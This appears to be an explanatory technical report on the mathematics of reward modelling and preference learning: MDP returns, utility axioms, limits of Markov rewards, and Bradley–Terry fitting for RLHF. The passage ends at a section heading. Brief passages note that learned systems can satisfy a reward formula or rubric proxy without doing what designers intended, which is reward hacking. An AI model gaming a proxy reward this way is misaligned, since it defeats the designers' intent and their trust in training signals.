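# The mathematics of specifying objectives for learned systems: reward modelling and preference learning

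## Background: rewards, preferences and the probability that links them

Reward modelling is a way of giving a machine-learning system its objective. People compare examples of behaviour, a statistical procedure turns their comparisons into a function that scores behaviour, and a training algorithm adjusts the system until its behaviour scores well. Preference learning, an older field with roots in economics, psychology and statistics, studies how to infer what people value from what they choose.

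### Why learn an objective

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error to increase a number called its reward. The reward for a video game is easy to write because the game already keeps score. It is harder to write one for a robot that cleans a table or scrambles an egg. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, pointed out that the reward for such a task has to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and that a simple formula often leads to behaviour that satisfies the formula without doing what the person who wrote it wanted. Demonstrating the task is one alternative, but a person cannot easily demonstrate a movement for a machine with many joints and a body unlike a human one. People can often still recognise the right behaviour when they see it.

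Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and asked which clip was better. With 900 such comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do repeated backflips and land upright each time, though nobody had written a formula for a backflip. The researchers asked for comparisons because they found that people compare clips much more consistently than they score them.

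Text has the same problem. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert prints two chatbots' poems about an optimistic goldfish and asks which is better. Unlike a question about who is president, this one has no correct answer to check against. Most readers will still prefer one of the poems, and their preferences can be used as data.

### Rewards over time

The usual model of a system that acts repeatedly is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule that gives the probability of each next state after each action, a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, and not on anything earlier. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy produces a trajectory of states and actions, and the return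 of that trajectory is

r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

With γ = 0.8, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps from now adds 0.64 to the return. The standard aim is to find a policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over all the trajectories the policy might produce.

For example, suppose a cleaning robot is in a room with two states, dirty and clean. In the dirty room the robot can scrub, with a reward of −1 for the effort, or rest, with a reward of 0. Each scrub cleans the room with probability 0.5. Once the room is clean it stays clean, and the robot can only rest, with a reward of 2 at every step. The room starts dirty and γ is 0.8.

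Suppose the robot scrubs until the room is clean. The chance that it is still scrubbing halves at each step, so the expected discounted number of scrubs is 1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 5/3. The discounted number of steps of any kind is 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, which leaves 10/3 for resting in the clean room. These totals are the policy's visit counts. Multiplying each one by its reward and adding gives the expected return:

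(5/3)(−1) + (10/3)(2) = 5.

The same thing works in general. Write η(s, a) for the sum over time of γᵗ times the probability that the system is in state s and takes action a at step t. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the terms of the return can be grouped by state and action, and

expected return = Σ η(s, a) r(s, a) = η · r.

Papers usually call η the occupancy measure. *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures* (2022) extends the definition to policies that remember earlier steps. The identity is useful because it splits the calculation into two steps. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, the step from policy to visit counts does not involve the reward, and the step from visit counts to expected return is linear. If the penalty for scrubbing rises, we therefore don't need to simulate the robot again.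 With a penalty of c per scrub, the expected return is 20/3 − 5c/3, so scrubbing beats doing nothing as long as c is below 4.

| Policy in the dirty room | Dirty, scrub | Dirty, rest | Clean, rest | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always scrub | 5/3 | 0 | 10/3 | 5 |
| Toss a fair coin at each step | 5/4 | 5/4 | 5/2 | 15/4 |
| Always rest | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The middle row is a weighted average of the other two, with weight 3/4 on scrubbing and 1/4 on resting, and its expected return is the same weighted average. (The weights are unequal because a robot that tosses a coin still ends up with a clean room fairly soon.) So expected return is linear in the visit counts, though not in the action probabilities. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) notes that, with finitely many states and actions, the visit counts that policies can achieve fill a convex polytope, a flat-sided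 solid in many dimensions, whose corners belong to policies that never randomise. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear programming problem. A linear function on such a solid reaches its maximum at a corner, so at least one of the best policies never randomises.

### One prompt, one response

A chatbot that answers a single prompt is a one-step Markov decision process. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) treat the prompt x as the state and the whole response y as the action. Many methods also treat prompts as independent of one another, which makes the problem a "contextual bandit". Because there is only one step, the return is the reward r(x, y), and the discount factor has no effect. For a given prompt, the visit counts are the probabilities π(y | x), and the expected return is Σ π(y | x) r(x, y).

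The smallest interesting case, which this report calls the three-response example, has one prompt and three possible responses, A, B and C, with true rewards 2, 1 and 0. A policy that gives each response probability 1/3 has an expected reward of 1. Changing the probabilities to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 raises this to 1.2 + 0.3 + 0 = 1.5. The best policy always answers A and has an expected reward of 2. A policy's regret is the difference between the best policy's expected reward and its own, so the first two policies have regrets of 1 and 0.5 respectively.

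### When preferences behave like numbers

It is not obvious that a single number can stand for what someone wants. The classic argument that it can comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in 1947 that a person whose preferences meet four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some number. Their theorem concerns lotteries, that is, lists of outcomes with a probability for each. Write L ≽ M when the person likes lottery L at least as much as lottery M, and pL + (1 − p)N for the lottery that leads to L with probability p and to N otherwise. The four axioms apply to all lotteries L, M and N:

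- Completeness: L ≽ M or M ≽ L. Both can hold, and then the person is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if L ≽ M and M ≽ N, then L ≽ N.
- Continuity: if L ≽ M ≽ N, there is some probability p at which the person is indifferent between M and pL + (1 − p)N.
- Independence: L ≽ M exactly when pL + (1 − p)N ≽ pM + (1 − p)N, for every p above 0.

Independence is the least obvious of these. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) give the example of a person who prefers an apple to a banana and must choose between two coins with the same probability of heads. One coin gives an apple on heads and the other gives a banana, while both give chocolate on tails. Independence requires the person to prefer the apple coin, whatever the probability of heads, because the coins differ only in the fruit they give.

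If all four axioms hold, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that L ≽ M exactly when the expected utility of L is at least that of M. The proof constructs u, as the three-response example shows. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C. We can set u(A) = 2 and u(C) = 0 because the ends of the scale are arbitrary. By continuity, there is a probability p at which the person is indifferent between B for certain and a lottery that gives A with probability p and C with probability 1 − p, so u(B) must be 2p. A person who is indifferent at p = 0.5 has u(B) = 1, while someone with the same ranking who is indifferent at p = 0.9 has u(B) = 1.8, so the ranking alone does not determine u(B).

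The utility function is unique up to scale and shift. Multiplying every utility by a positive constant, or adding a constant to all of them, changes no choice between lotteries. For example, utilities of 25, 15 and 5 represent the same preferences as 2, 1 and 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares this to temperature, where Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero point and in the size of a degree.

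The theorem gives weaker support for reward functions than is often assumed. Its outcomes can be anything, including whole histories of what a system saw and did, but then u scores whole histories rather than individual steps. Bowling and colleagues show that one can always define the reward for a step as the utility it adds to the history so far. That reward may depend on everything that came before, whereas the reward in a Markov decision process depends only on the current state and action. To get a reward that depends only on the latest step, they need a fifth axiom: putting the same step before two possible futures must multiply the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that step. This factor is the discount.

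The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes challenges to the original four axioms from infinite value, incomparable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. An infinitely bad outcome, for instance, violates continuity, because no chance of it is small enough to be worth taking. Lambert raises the more practical concerns that the preferences of the people who supply the comparisons drift, perhaps even within one long labelling session, and that the way a screen displays the options can influence their choices.

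### From preferences to probabilities

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's ideal person always picks A over B if u(A) is greater than u(B). Real annotators disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, so a model of their choices has to assign probabilities. It usually does this with the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any real number into a probability. For example, σ(0) = 0.5 and σ(1) = 1/(1 + 0.368) = 0.73. The Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a person prefers A to B at σ(r(A) − r(B)), so in the three-response example people choose A over B 73% of the time and A over C 88% of the time.

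This reward comes from how often people choose a thing, while a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility comes from what gambles they would accept to get it. The two are not obviously the same quantity, so treating them as one requires a further assumption.

Maximum likelihood estimates a probability from observed choices by picking the value that makes those choices most probable. Suppose three of four people prefer A to B. If each person independently prefers A with probability p, the probability of those four answers is p³(1 − p). Setting the derivative, 3p² − 4p³, to zero gives a maximum at p = 3/4. In practice people maximise the logarithm of the likelihood, which peaks at the same p and turns a long product into a sum.

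The last tool measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of a policy π from a reference policy π_ref is Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)). It is zero when the two are identical and positive otherwise. If the reference gives A, B and C a probability of 1/3 each and the new policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is

0.6 ln 1.8 + 0.3 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.3 = 0.353 − 0.032 − 0.120 = 0.201.

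A policy that always answers A is further from the reference, with a divergence of ln 3 ≈ 1.10. The divergence depends on the order of the two distributions, and swapping them in the first calculation gives 0.241. It is infinite if the policy can produce a response that has probability zero under the reference.

### The pipeline, and what developers do in 2026

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) combines these pieces. In the standard version that Liu and colleagues describe, developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model to imitate good responses written by people. They then have people compare pairs of the model's responses, and fit a reward model to the comparisons by maximum likelihood. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm, commonly proximal policy optimisation, trains the language model to maximise the reward model's score minus β times the KL divergence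 from a reference policy, usually the fine-tuned model from the first step. Lambert writes in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the same textbook, that the reward model takes the place of the environment that supplies rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning. The 2017 backflip experiment had no imitation step, and the researchers kept collecting comparisons while the policy trained.

By 2026, a reward model fitted to comparisons is only one of several sources of the reward. For mathematics and code, developers often use a program that checks the final answer or runs tests. For open-ended tasks, they increasingly write a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model checks one by one. In the simplest version, which *RubricArmor* (2026) uses, the reward is the fraction of criteria that the response meets, so a response that meets three of four scores 0.75. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided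 Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) gives the more general form, a weighted sum of scores. It also relates rubrics to "constitutions", which are lists of written principles that apply to every prompt, whereas a rubric can be specific to one.

Reward models fitted to preferences work for almost any task, but as *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) observes, they need human comparisons and can be opaque, while automatic checks are reliable but need an outcome that a program can check. Rubrics fill part of the gap between the two, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports that they depend strongly on the quality of the model doing the checking. They are also still proxies for what people want, as *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows with experiments.

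Developers therefore mix them. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites work that used automatic checks for closed-form problems and rubrics for open-ended questions, and found that the combination did better than either alone. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek uses rule-based checks and test cases where answers are easy to verify, and has dropped conventional reward models for other tasks. For those tasks, the network that writes the responses also judges them with the help of rubrics, and reinforcement learning trains it to do both. DeepSeek still collects some human annotations, but says that a small and varied set is enough. The reward is still a function r(x, y) that training pushes upwards, whether it comes from a fitted model, a test suite or a rubric, so most of the mathematics of rewards carries over,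 but the statistics of fitting a reward to comparisons applies only where there is comparison data.

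## A task that no reward function can express

A Markov reward depends only on the current state and action. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that no Markov reward can express some tasks, and an environment with two states is enough to show why.

### Keeping to one side

Suppose a delivery robot moves back and forth forever between two corridors, starting in corridor 1. In each corridor it can keep left (action 1) or keep right (action 2), and either way it then goes to the other corridor. People walking towards it don't mind which side it uses, as long as it uses the same side in both corridors. Let J(i, j) be the expected return of the policy that takes action i in corridor 1 and action j in corridor 2. We want a reward function for which J(1,1) and J(2,2) are both greater than either J(1,2) or J(2,1).

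With γ = 0.8, the discounted number of visits to corridor 1 is 1 + 0.64 + 0.64² + … = 2.78, and for corridor 2 it is 0.8 times as much, or 2.22. The robot's actions do not affect where it goes next, so these totals are the same for every policy, and

J(i, j) = 2.78 r(1, i) + 2.22 r(2, j).

Now add up the returns of the two wanted policies. Between them they take each action once in each corridor. So do the two unwanted policies, and therefore

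J(1,1) + J(2,2) = J(1,2) + J(2,1).

If both wanted policies had higher returns than both unwanted ones, the left side of the equation would be larger than the right side, which no reward function can achieve. For example, a reward of 1 for keeping left and 0 for keeping right gives "always left" a return of 5, the two mixed policies 2.78 and 2.22, and "always right" 0. Raising the reward for keeping right in one corridor does not help, because it raises the returns of "always right" and one of the unwanted mixed policies by the same amount.

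Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the robot must take different actions in the two states. They also mention a robot on a grid that may move in any direction, provided it always moves in the same one. Changing the transitions or the discount factor does not make their two-state task expressible. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give a general reason. Each state has a list of best actions, and the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose from the lists. If "always left" and "always right" are both optimal, both actions are on both lists, so going left in one state and right in the other is optimal too. For the same reason, no Markov reward makes it uniquely optimal to play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability.

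The same problem arises when a chatbot's answers to different prompts must be consistent. Suppose its users accept either British or American spelling but want the answers to two different prompts to use the same one. A reward r(x, y) scores each answer separately, so the equation above still holds, with the probabilities of the two prompts in place of the visit counts.

### What counts as a task

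Abel and colleagues consider three ways to define a task. The simplest is a set of acceptable policies. In the strict version, all acceptable policies must have the same return, and every other policy must have a lower one. In the looser version, the acceptable policies can have different returns, as long as each is higher than that of every unacceptable policy. Suppose that in the corridors every policy is acceptable except "always right". The reward of 1 for keeping left meets the looser standard, since the acceptable policies have returns of 5, 2.78 and 2.22, and "always right" has a return of 0. No reward function meets the strict standard, because if three of the four returns are equal, the equation makes the fourth equal as well.

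A task can also be a partial ordering of policies, which might mark some as excellent, some as tolerable and some as bad, and leave the rest unranked. This conveys more than a goal does, because telling a robot only to reach a goal doesn't specify whether walking into a fire is worse than standing still. Lastly, a task can be a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which could favour those that reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or at least reach a halfway point within twenty.

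For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward expresses, and their two-state example covers all three. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result for sets of acceptable policies as holding in every finite environment. That is too strong, because in an environment with one state, a reward of 1 for acceptable actions and 0 for the others always expresses the task.

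Inexpressible tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and tested 200 sets for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets were inexpressible. The share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike.

### Finding a reward when there is one

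The same paper gives an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or establishes that none exists. Since a policy's expected return is η · r, every requirement on the returns is a linear condition on the unknown rewards once we have computed the visit counts η. For a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm solves a linear program that looks for the largest margin ε such that

- all acceptable policies have the same return, and
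- each unacceptable policy's return is at least ε lower.

The rewards must stay within a fixed range, or scaling them up could make ε as large as we like. If the largest ε is positive, the solution gives a reward function that expresses the task, and otherwise no such function exists.

Checking every unacceptable policy would take too long, since 20 states with three actions each already allow about 3.5 billion deterministic policies. The algorithm checks only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. This is enough because changing any policy one state at a time can make it optimal without ever lowering its return. Any such path from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one passes through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy can be better than every fringe policy.

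In the corridor example, the fringe consists of the two mixed policies. The conditions include J(1,2) + ε ≤ J(1,1) and J(2,1) + ε ≤ J(2,2). Adding these gives J(1,2) + J(2,1) + 2ε ≤ J(1,1) + J(2,2). The two sums of J values are equal, so 2ε ≤ 0, which is impossible because ε is positive. The algorithm therefore correctly reports that no suitable reward function exists.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time for all three kinds of task, but only if rewards can take any value. Abel and colleagues prove that finding a reward for a policy ordering is NP-hard when each reward must be 0 or 1. The designer also needs to know the environment. Suppose action 1 leaves the robot where it is and action 2 moves it to the other state. In a second environment, the two actions swap effects. The task is to take action 1 in state 1 and action 2 in state 2, which keeps the robot in state 1 in the first environment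 and in state 2 in the second. No single reward on states works in both environments, although each has one that works.

### The reward hypothesis

These results bear on the reward hypothesis, a conjecture by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal can capture "all of what we mean by goals and purposes". Bowling and colleagues worked out the assumptions the hypothesis requires.

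They begin with preferences between lotteries over finite histories. One policy is at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the person always likes its lottery over histories so far at least as much. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms give each history a utility u. The exact form of the fifth axiom, called temporal γ-indifference, concerns a step t and two lotteries A and B over what might follow it. Write t·A for t followed by A. There must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that the person is indifferent between these two gambles:

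- t·A with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B;
- t·B with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

For instance, if γ(t) is 1, both gambles are fair coin tosses that differ only in whether t delays A or B, and the person must be indifferent between them.

The proof that this yields a Markov reward is short. Equal utilities for the two gambles mean, after multiplying by 1 + γ(t), that

u(t·A) + γ(t) u(B) = u(t·B) + γ(t) u(A).

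Let B be the empty history, set its utility to 0, and define the reward r(t) as the utility of t alone. Then

u(t·A) = r(t) + γ(t) u(A).

Applying this one step at a time gives a history the utility r(t₁) + γ(t₁) r(t₂) + γ(t₁) γ(t₂) r(t₃) + …, a return whose discount can vary from step to step. The converse also holds, so preferences have a Markov reward of this form exactly when they satisfy all five axioms. Bowling and colleagues have published the theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

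The corridor task breaks the fifth axiom. Let A be "keep left in corridor 2" and B be "keep right in corridor 2". Rearranging the equation gives

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) [u(A) − u(B)].

If t is "keep left in corridor 1", the person prefers t·A, so u(A) must be greater than u(B). If t is "keep right in corridor 1", the person prefers t·B, so u(A) must be less than u(B). These can't both be true. The task still satisfies the other four axioms, because we can give a utility of 1 to every history that keeps to one side and 0 to every other. So the task is rational by von Neumann and Morgenstern's standard, but it isn't Markov.

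Abel and colleagues give another type of counterexample, in which the designer requires a particular action in a state that the robot never reaches. Bowling and colleagues reject this task before any axiom applies, because they judge policies by the histories that the policies produce. Two policies that differ only in an unreachable state produce the same histories.

### Several aims, risk and possibility

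Skalse and Abate study three more practical families of tasks. They require a reward to rank all policies correctly, because training in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy.

In the first family, the designer has several rewards and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the resulting ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Suppose one policy scores 4 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 and 4, and a third, whose visit counts are halfway between theirs, scores 2 and 2. A designer who judges policies by their worse score prefers the third. But any single reward gives the third policy the average of the other two returns, so it cannot rank the third above both. By the same theorem, apart from degenerate cases, no single reward can express a rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties,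 or one that maximises speed subject to a minimum level of safety.

Bowling and colleagues show that constraints of this last kind can violate independence, one of the original four axioms. For example, suppose a robot should make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected safety score at 0 or above. Option A makes 1 delivery with a safety score of 0, and option B makes 3 with a score of −1, so A is better. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether the robot takes its chosen option or a third one, which makes no deliveries and has a safety score of 1. The robot then averages 0.5 deliveries if it chose A and 1.5 if it chose B. Both mixtures meet the constraint, so the preference reverses.

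*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that animals' drives resemble such constraints, because an animal dies if its body goes beyond certain limits. On this view, having many drives does not by itself rule out a single reward. A fixed formula can combine the drives, and if their weights depend on the context, the state can include that context.

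Skalse and Abate's second family involves risk. Many people would take a certain return of 5 over an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often model this with a concave utility such as the square root, which gives 2.24 for the certain return and an average of 1.66 for the gamble. Skalse and Abate prove that if γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories the same way, their returns differ only in scale and shift. So no Markov reward has a return equal to the square root of another's. The ranking includes trajectories that may be impossible in a particular environment, and in some environments a designer who knows the layout can still find a Markov reward that works.

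The third family, called modal tasks, depends on what a system could do as well as on what it does. For example, a robot might be required to always be able to return to its starting point, whether or not it ever goes back. For any one environment, a designer can work out which states allow a return and penalise the others. But no single reward function does this in every environment, and working out the states by hand defeats much of the purpose of a system that learns in unfamiliar surroundings.

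### Other ways to write an objective

A Markov reward is one of many ways to specify an objective. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 of them by which rankings of policies each can produce. The table applies six of the paper's definitions to the corridors.

| Specification | What it uses to rank policies | Can it express the corridor task? |
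|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | Expected discounted sum of rewards | No |
| Limit-average reward | Long-run average reward per step | No |
| Regularised reward | Expected discounted reward, minus a charge that depends on the action probabilities in each state | No |
| Nonlinear function of expected return | f(J), for any function f | Yes: reward 1 for keeping left, with f(J) = (J − 2.5)² |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a formula about the whole trajectory is true | Yes: "always left, or always right" |
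| Reward machine | Expected discounted reward, with a small automaton that tracks events and selects the reward | Yes: remember the last side used, and pay 1 for using it again |

Like the first row, the second and third fail because each corridor still contributes a separate amount to the total. Subramani and colleagues prove that each of the last five rows can express some task that the other four cannot. Ranking all policies directly is the most expressive option, but they suspect that no method can optimise such a ranking in general.

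Computational convenience is also a large part of why Markov rewards remain standard. Abel and Ho note that these rewards suit dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. They consider it an open question how much of this convenience a designer must give up for a more expressive language.

### Adding memory

A simple reply to the corridor example is to add the missing information to the state. Suppose the state records both the corridor and the side the robot used last, and the reward is 1 whenever the robot uses the same side again and 0 otherwise. "Always left" and "always right" now both earn 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 4, while the two mixed policies change sides at every step and earn 0. The fifth axiom holds again because keeping left after keeping left is now a different step from keeping left after keeping right.

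Adding memory to a system's state can also accommodate some attitudes to risk. Bowling and colleagues describe a system that receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses 0 or 1. Its designer dislikes variance in the total. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with a variance of 0.25. Choosing the opposite of the first number always gives a total of 1, which is better if the designer deducts more than 2 from the average for each unit of variance. The system can choose the opposite only if its state includes the first number.

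The larger problem is that the number of states can grow quickly. The corridors need only five states instead of two, including one for the start, when there is no previous side to remember. But a task that depends on the last ten left-or-right choices can need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of each state. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one reason for studying Markov rewards instead of rewards that depend on the whole history. The designer also has to know which parts of the history to include in the state, so part of the task is specified in the state instead of the reward.

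Robots that learn from cameras face a version of this problem. *Rewarding DINO* (2026) presents a reward model that scores images, and acknowledges that the model can give two identical images the same reward even when something relevant is out of view. In theory, a memory or access to the entire trajectory would fix this. In the paper's benchmark, two cameras usually show the whole scene.

Adding memory to the state does not help a designer who judges policies by the worse of their two scores. Expected return is linear in the visit counts however large the state is, so a policy whose visit counts are halfway between those of two others can't have a higher expected return than both.

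This matters for learned rewards because many reward-learning methods assume a Markov reward, as Subramani and colleagues point out. The reward models in these methods, including the one behind the 2017 backflip, assign a number to each step. Suppose people compare clips of the robot passing once through both corridors, and always prefer a clip in which it keeps to one side over one in which it switches. They see each of the four possible comparisons equally often. If a clip's score is the sum of the rewards for its two steps, the four differences in score between the preferred clip and the other must add up to zero, by the same argument as before. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the log-likelihood is the sum of ln σ(difference) over the comparisons. Since ln σ is concave, this sum is largest when all four differences are zero. The best-fitting reward model therefore gives every clip the same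 score, however many comparisons are collected. It predicts that either clip in a pair is equally likely to be preferred, even though the people never disagree.

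## Estimating a reward from pairwise comparisons

No Markov reward could explain the choices between the corridor clips, however many comparisons people made. When a reward can explain people's choices, fitting one is a form of logistic regression, the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome.

### Deriving the Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo introduced the model in 1929 to rate players in chess tournaments. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry formulated it again in 1952 for experiments in which judges compare items in pairs, such as taste tests. Luck can make the result of a game random, but the source of randomness is less obvious when a person reads two responses and picks one.

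Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give assumptions that lead to the Bradley-Terry model. Each response y has a fixed reward r(y). An annotator perceives r(y) + g(y), where g(y) is a personal error, and picks the response with the higher perceived value. The errors are independent draws from the standard Gumbel distribution, for which the probability of a value below t is exp(−e⁻ᵗ).

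Let z = r(A) − r(B). The annotator picks A if g(B) is less than g(A) + z. If g(A) happens to equal t, this has probability exp(−e⁻⁽ᵗ⁺ᶻ⁾). Averaging over t, which has density e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ), gives

P(A preferred to B) = ∫ e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ) exp(−e⁻⁽ᵗ⁺ᶻ⁾) dt = ∫ e⁻ᵗ exp(−e⁻ᵗ(1 + e⁻ᶻ)) dt.

Substituting s = e⁻ᵗ turns this into the integral of exp(−s(1 + e⁻ᶻ)) over all positive s. The integral equals 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) = σ(z), which is the preference probability in the Bradley–Terry model.

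Normally distributed errors would give the psychologist Louis Thurstone's older model, which uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. The two models make similar predictions for moderate reward gaps. With equal error variance, Thurstone's model predicts that people choose the better response 71% of the time for a reward gap of 1 and 86% for a gap of 2, compared with 73% and 88% under Bradley and Terry's.

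The derivation also shows that the size of the errors sets the unit of reward. If every error were twice as large, rewards twice as far apart would produce the same choices. A gap of 1 therefore means only that annotators choose the better response 73% of the time. The assumptions leave out systematic mistakes and lasting disagreements between groups of annotators, which later sections cover.

### The loss and its gradient

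Suppose a person chose response y₊ over response y₋, and let z = r(y₊) − r(y₋). The model gives this choice probability σ(z), so maximum likelihood means minimising the sum, over all comparisons, of

loss = −ln σ(z) = ln(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The derivative of the loss with respect to z is −(1 − σ(z)), which is minus the probability that the model gave to the choice the person did not make. If the reward depends on parameters θ, the chain rule gives

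gradient = −(1 − σ(z)) × (∇r(y₊) − ∇r(y₋)).

Each training step moves against the gradient, which raises the reward of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. The step is small when the model already predicted the choice. At z = 2, the loss is 0.13 and the multiplier 1 − σ(z) is 0.12. At z = −2, where the model gave the rejected response the higher reward, the loss is 2.13 and the multiplier is 0.88.

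In the simplest parametric version, r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y), where φ is a list of numerical features of the prompt and response. Then z = θ · (φ(x, y₊) − φ(x, y₋)), and Liu and colleagues note that the problem is exactly logistic regression on feature differences. A language model can supply the features. Lambert describes the usual design, in which a small linear layer converts the network's internal representation of the last token into a single score. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, that representation has 4,096 numbers. Developers normally train the whole network along with the new layer.

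### Fitting the three-response example

Suppose people compare each pair of the responses A, B and C 100 times. A beats B 73 times, B beats C 73 times, and A beats C 88 times. If all three rewards start at 0, the model predicts 50 wins for each response in every pair. The derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to a response's reward is its actual number of wins minus its predicted number. For A this is (73 − 50) + (88 − 50) = 61, for B it is 0, and for C it is −61. Adding 0.01 times these values to the rewards gives 0.61, 0 and −0.61. The model now predicts 142 wins for A, which is 19 fewer than the actual 161, so the next step raises A's reward by another 0.19.

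The process stops when every response's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Since the data treat A and C symmetrically, both adjacent gaps have the same value a, and the condition is

100σ(a) + 100σ(2a) = 161,

which has the solution a = 0.995.

| Comparison | Wins out of 100 | Gap from this pair alone | Gap in the joint fit | True gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 73 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
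| B over C | 73 | 0.995 | 0.995 | 1 |
| A over C | 88 | 1.992 | 1.991 | 2 |

The fit is this close because the win counts are the expected ones, rounded. Real counts would vary by chance. A comparison with a gap of z adds σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) to the statistical information about that gap, so the 100 direct comparisons of A and B add 19.7. The comparisons of A with C and B with C add 6.8, which brings the total to 26.5 and gives the estimated gap between A and B a standard error of 1/√26.5 = 0.19. Halving the error would take four times as many comparisons.

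The indirect contribution follows the rule for electrical conductors in series, 19.7 × 10.5/(19.7 + 10.5) = 6.8. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) use this analogy for any number of items in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*. They treat each compared pair as a wire and show that the error in an estimated gap depends on the resistance between the two items. Many short, independent paths between two items make their gap easy to estimate, even if nobody compares them directly.

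Annotators can also rank several responses at once. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry to rankings by choosing the best response with probability proportional to eʳ, then repeating the choice among those that remain. In the three-response example, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.665 × 0.731 = 0.49. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI split each ranking into pairs and used the ordinary loss. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge to the right answer, but that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of large samples.

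### What comparisons cannot determine

The fit determines gaps between rewards but not the rewards themselves. To see exactly what is missing, suppose that r is the true reward and let

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x),

where c(x) is any number that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a comparison have the same prompt, so c(x) cancels from every gap. The two rewards then give every possible dataset the same likelihood, and no amount of data can favour one over the other.

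The comparison probabilities determine the reward up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Suppose two rewards r and r′ give the same probability to every comparison between responses to the same prompt. Since σ is strictly increasing, equal probabilities mean equal reward gaps, so r′(x, y) − r′(x, w) = r(x, y) − r(x, w) for all responses y and w. Therefore r′(x, y) − r(x, y) has the same value for every response to x. Calling that value c(x) gives the formula above, r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + c(x).

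So the rewards 2, 1 and 0 are indistinguishable from 102, 101 and 100. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 is different, because it raises the predicted share of people who prefer A to B from 73% to 88%. The missing constant does no harm when a system only has to choose between answers to a given prompt, because it raises the expected reward of every policy by the same amount. It does make it meaningless to say that an answer to one prompt has a higher learned reward than an answer to another. (Rewards for whole trajectories have further ambiguities, which a later section covers.)

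Having people compare answers to different prompts would determine the constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues argue that such comparisons can also be easier to label correctly. Under their assumptions, answers to different prompts differ more in quality on average than two answers to the same prompt, and people make fewer mistakes when the difference is large.

### When the estimate runs off to infinity

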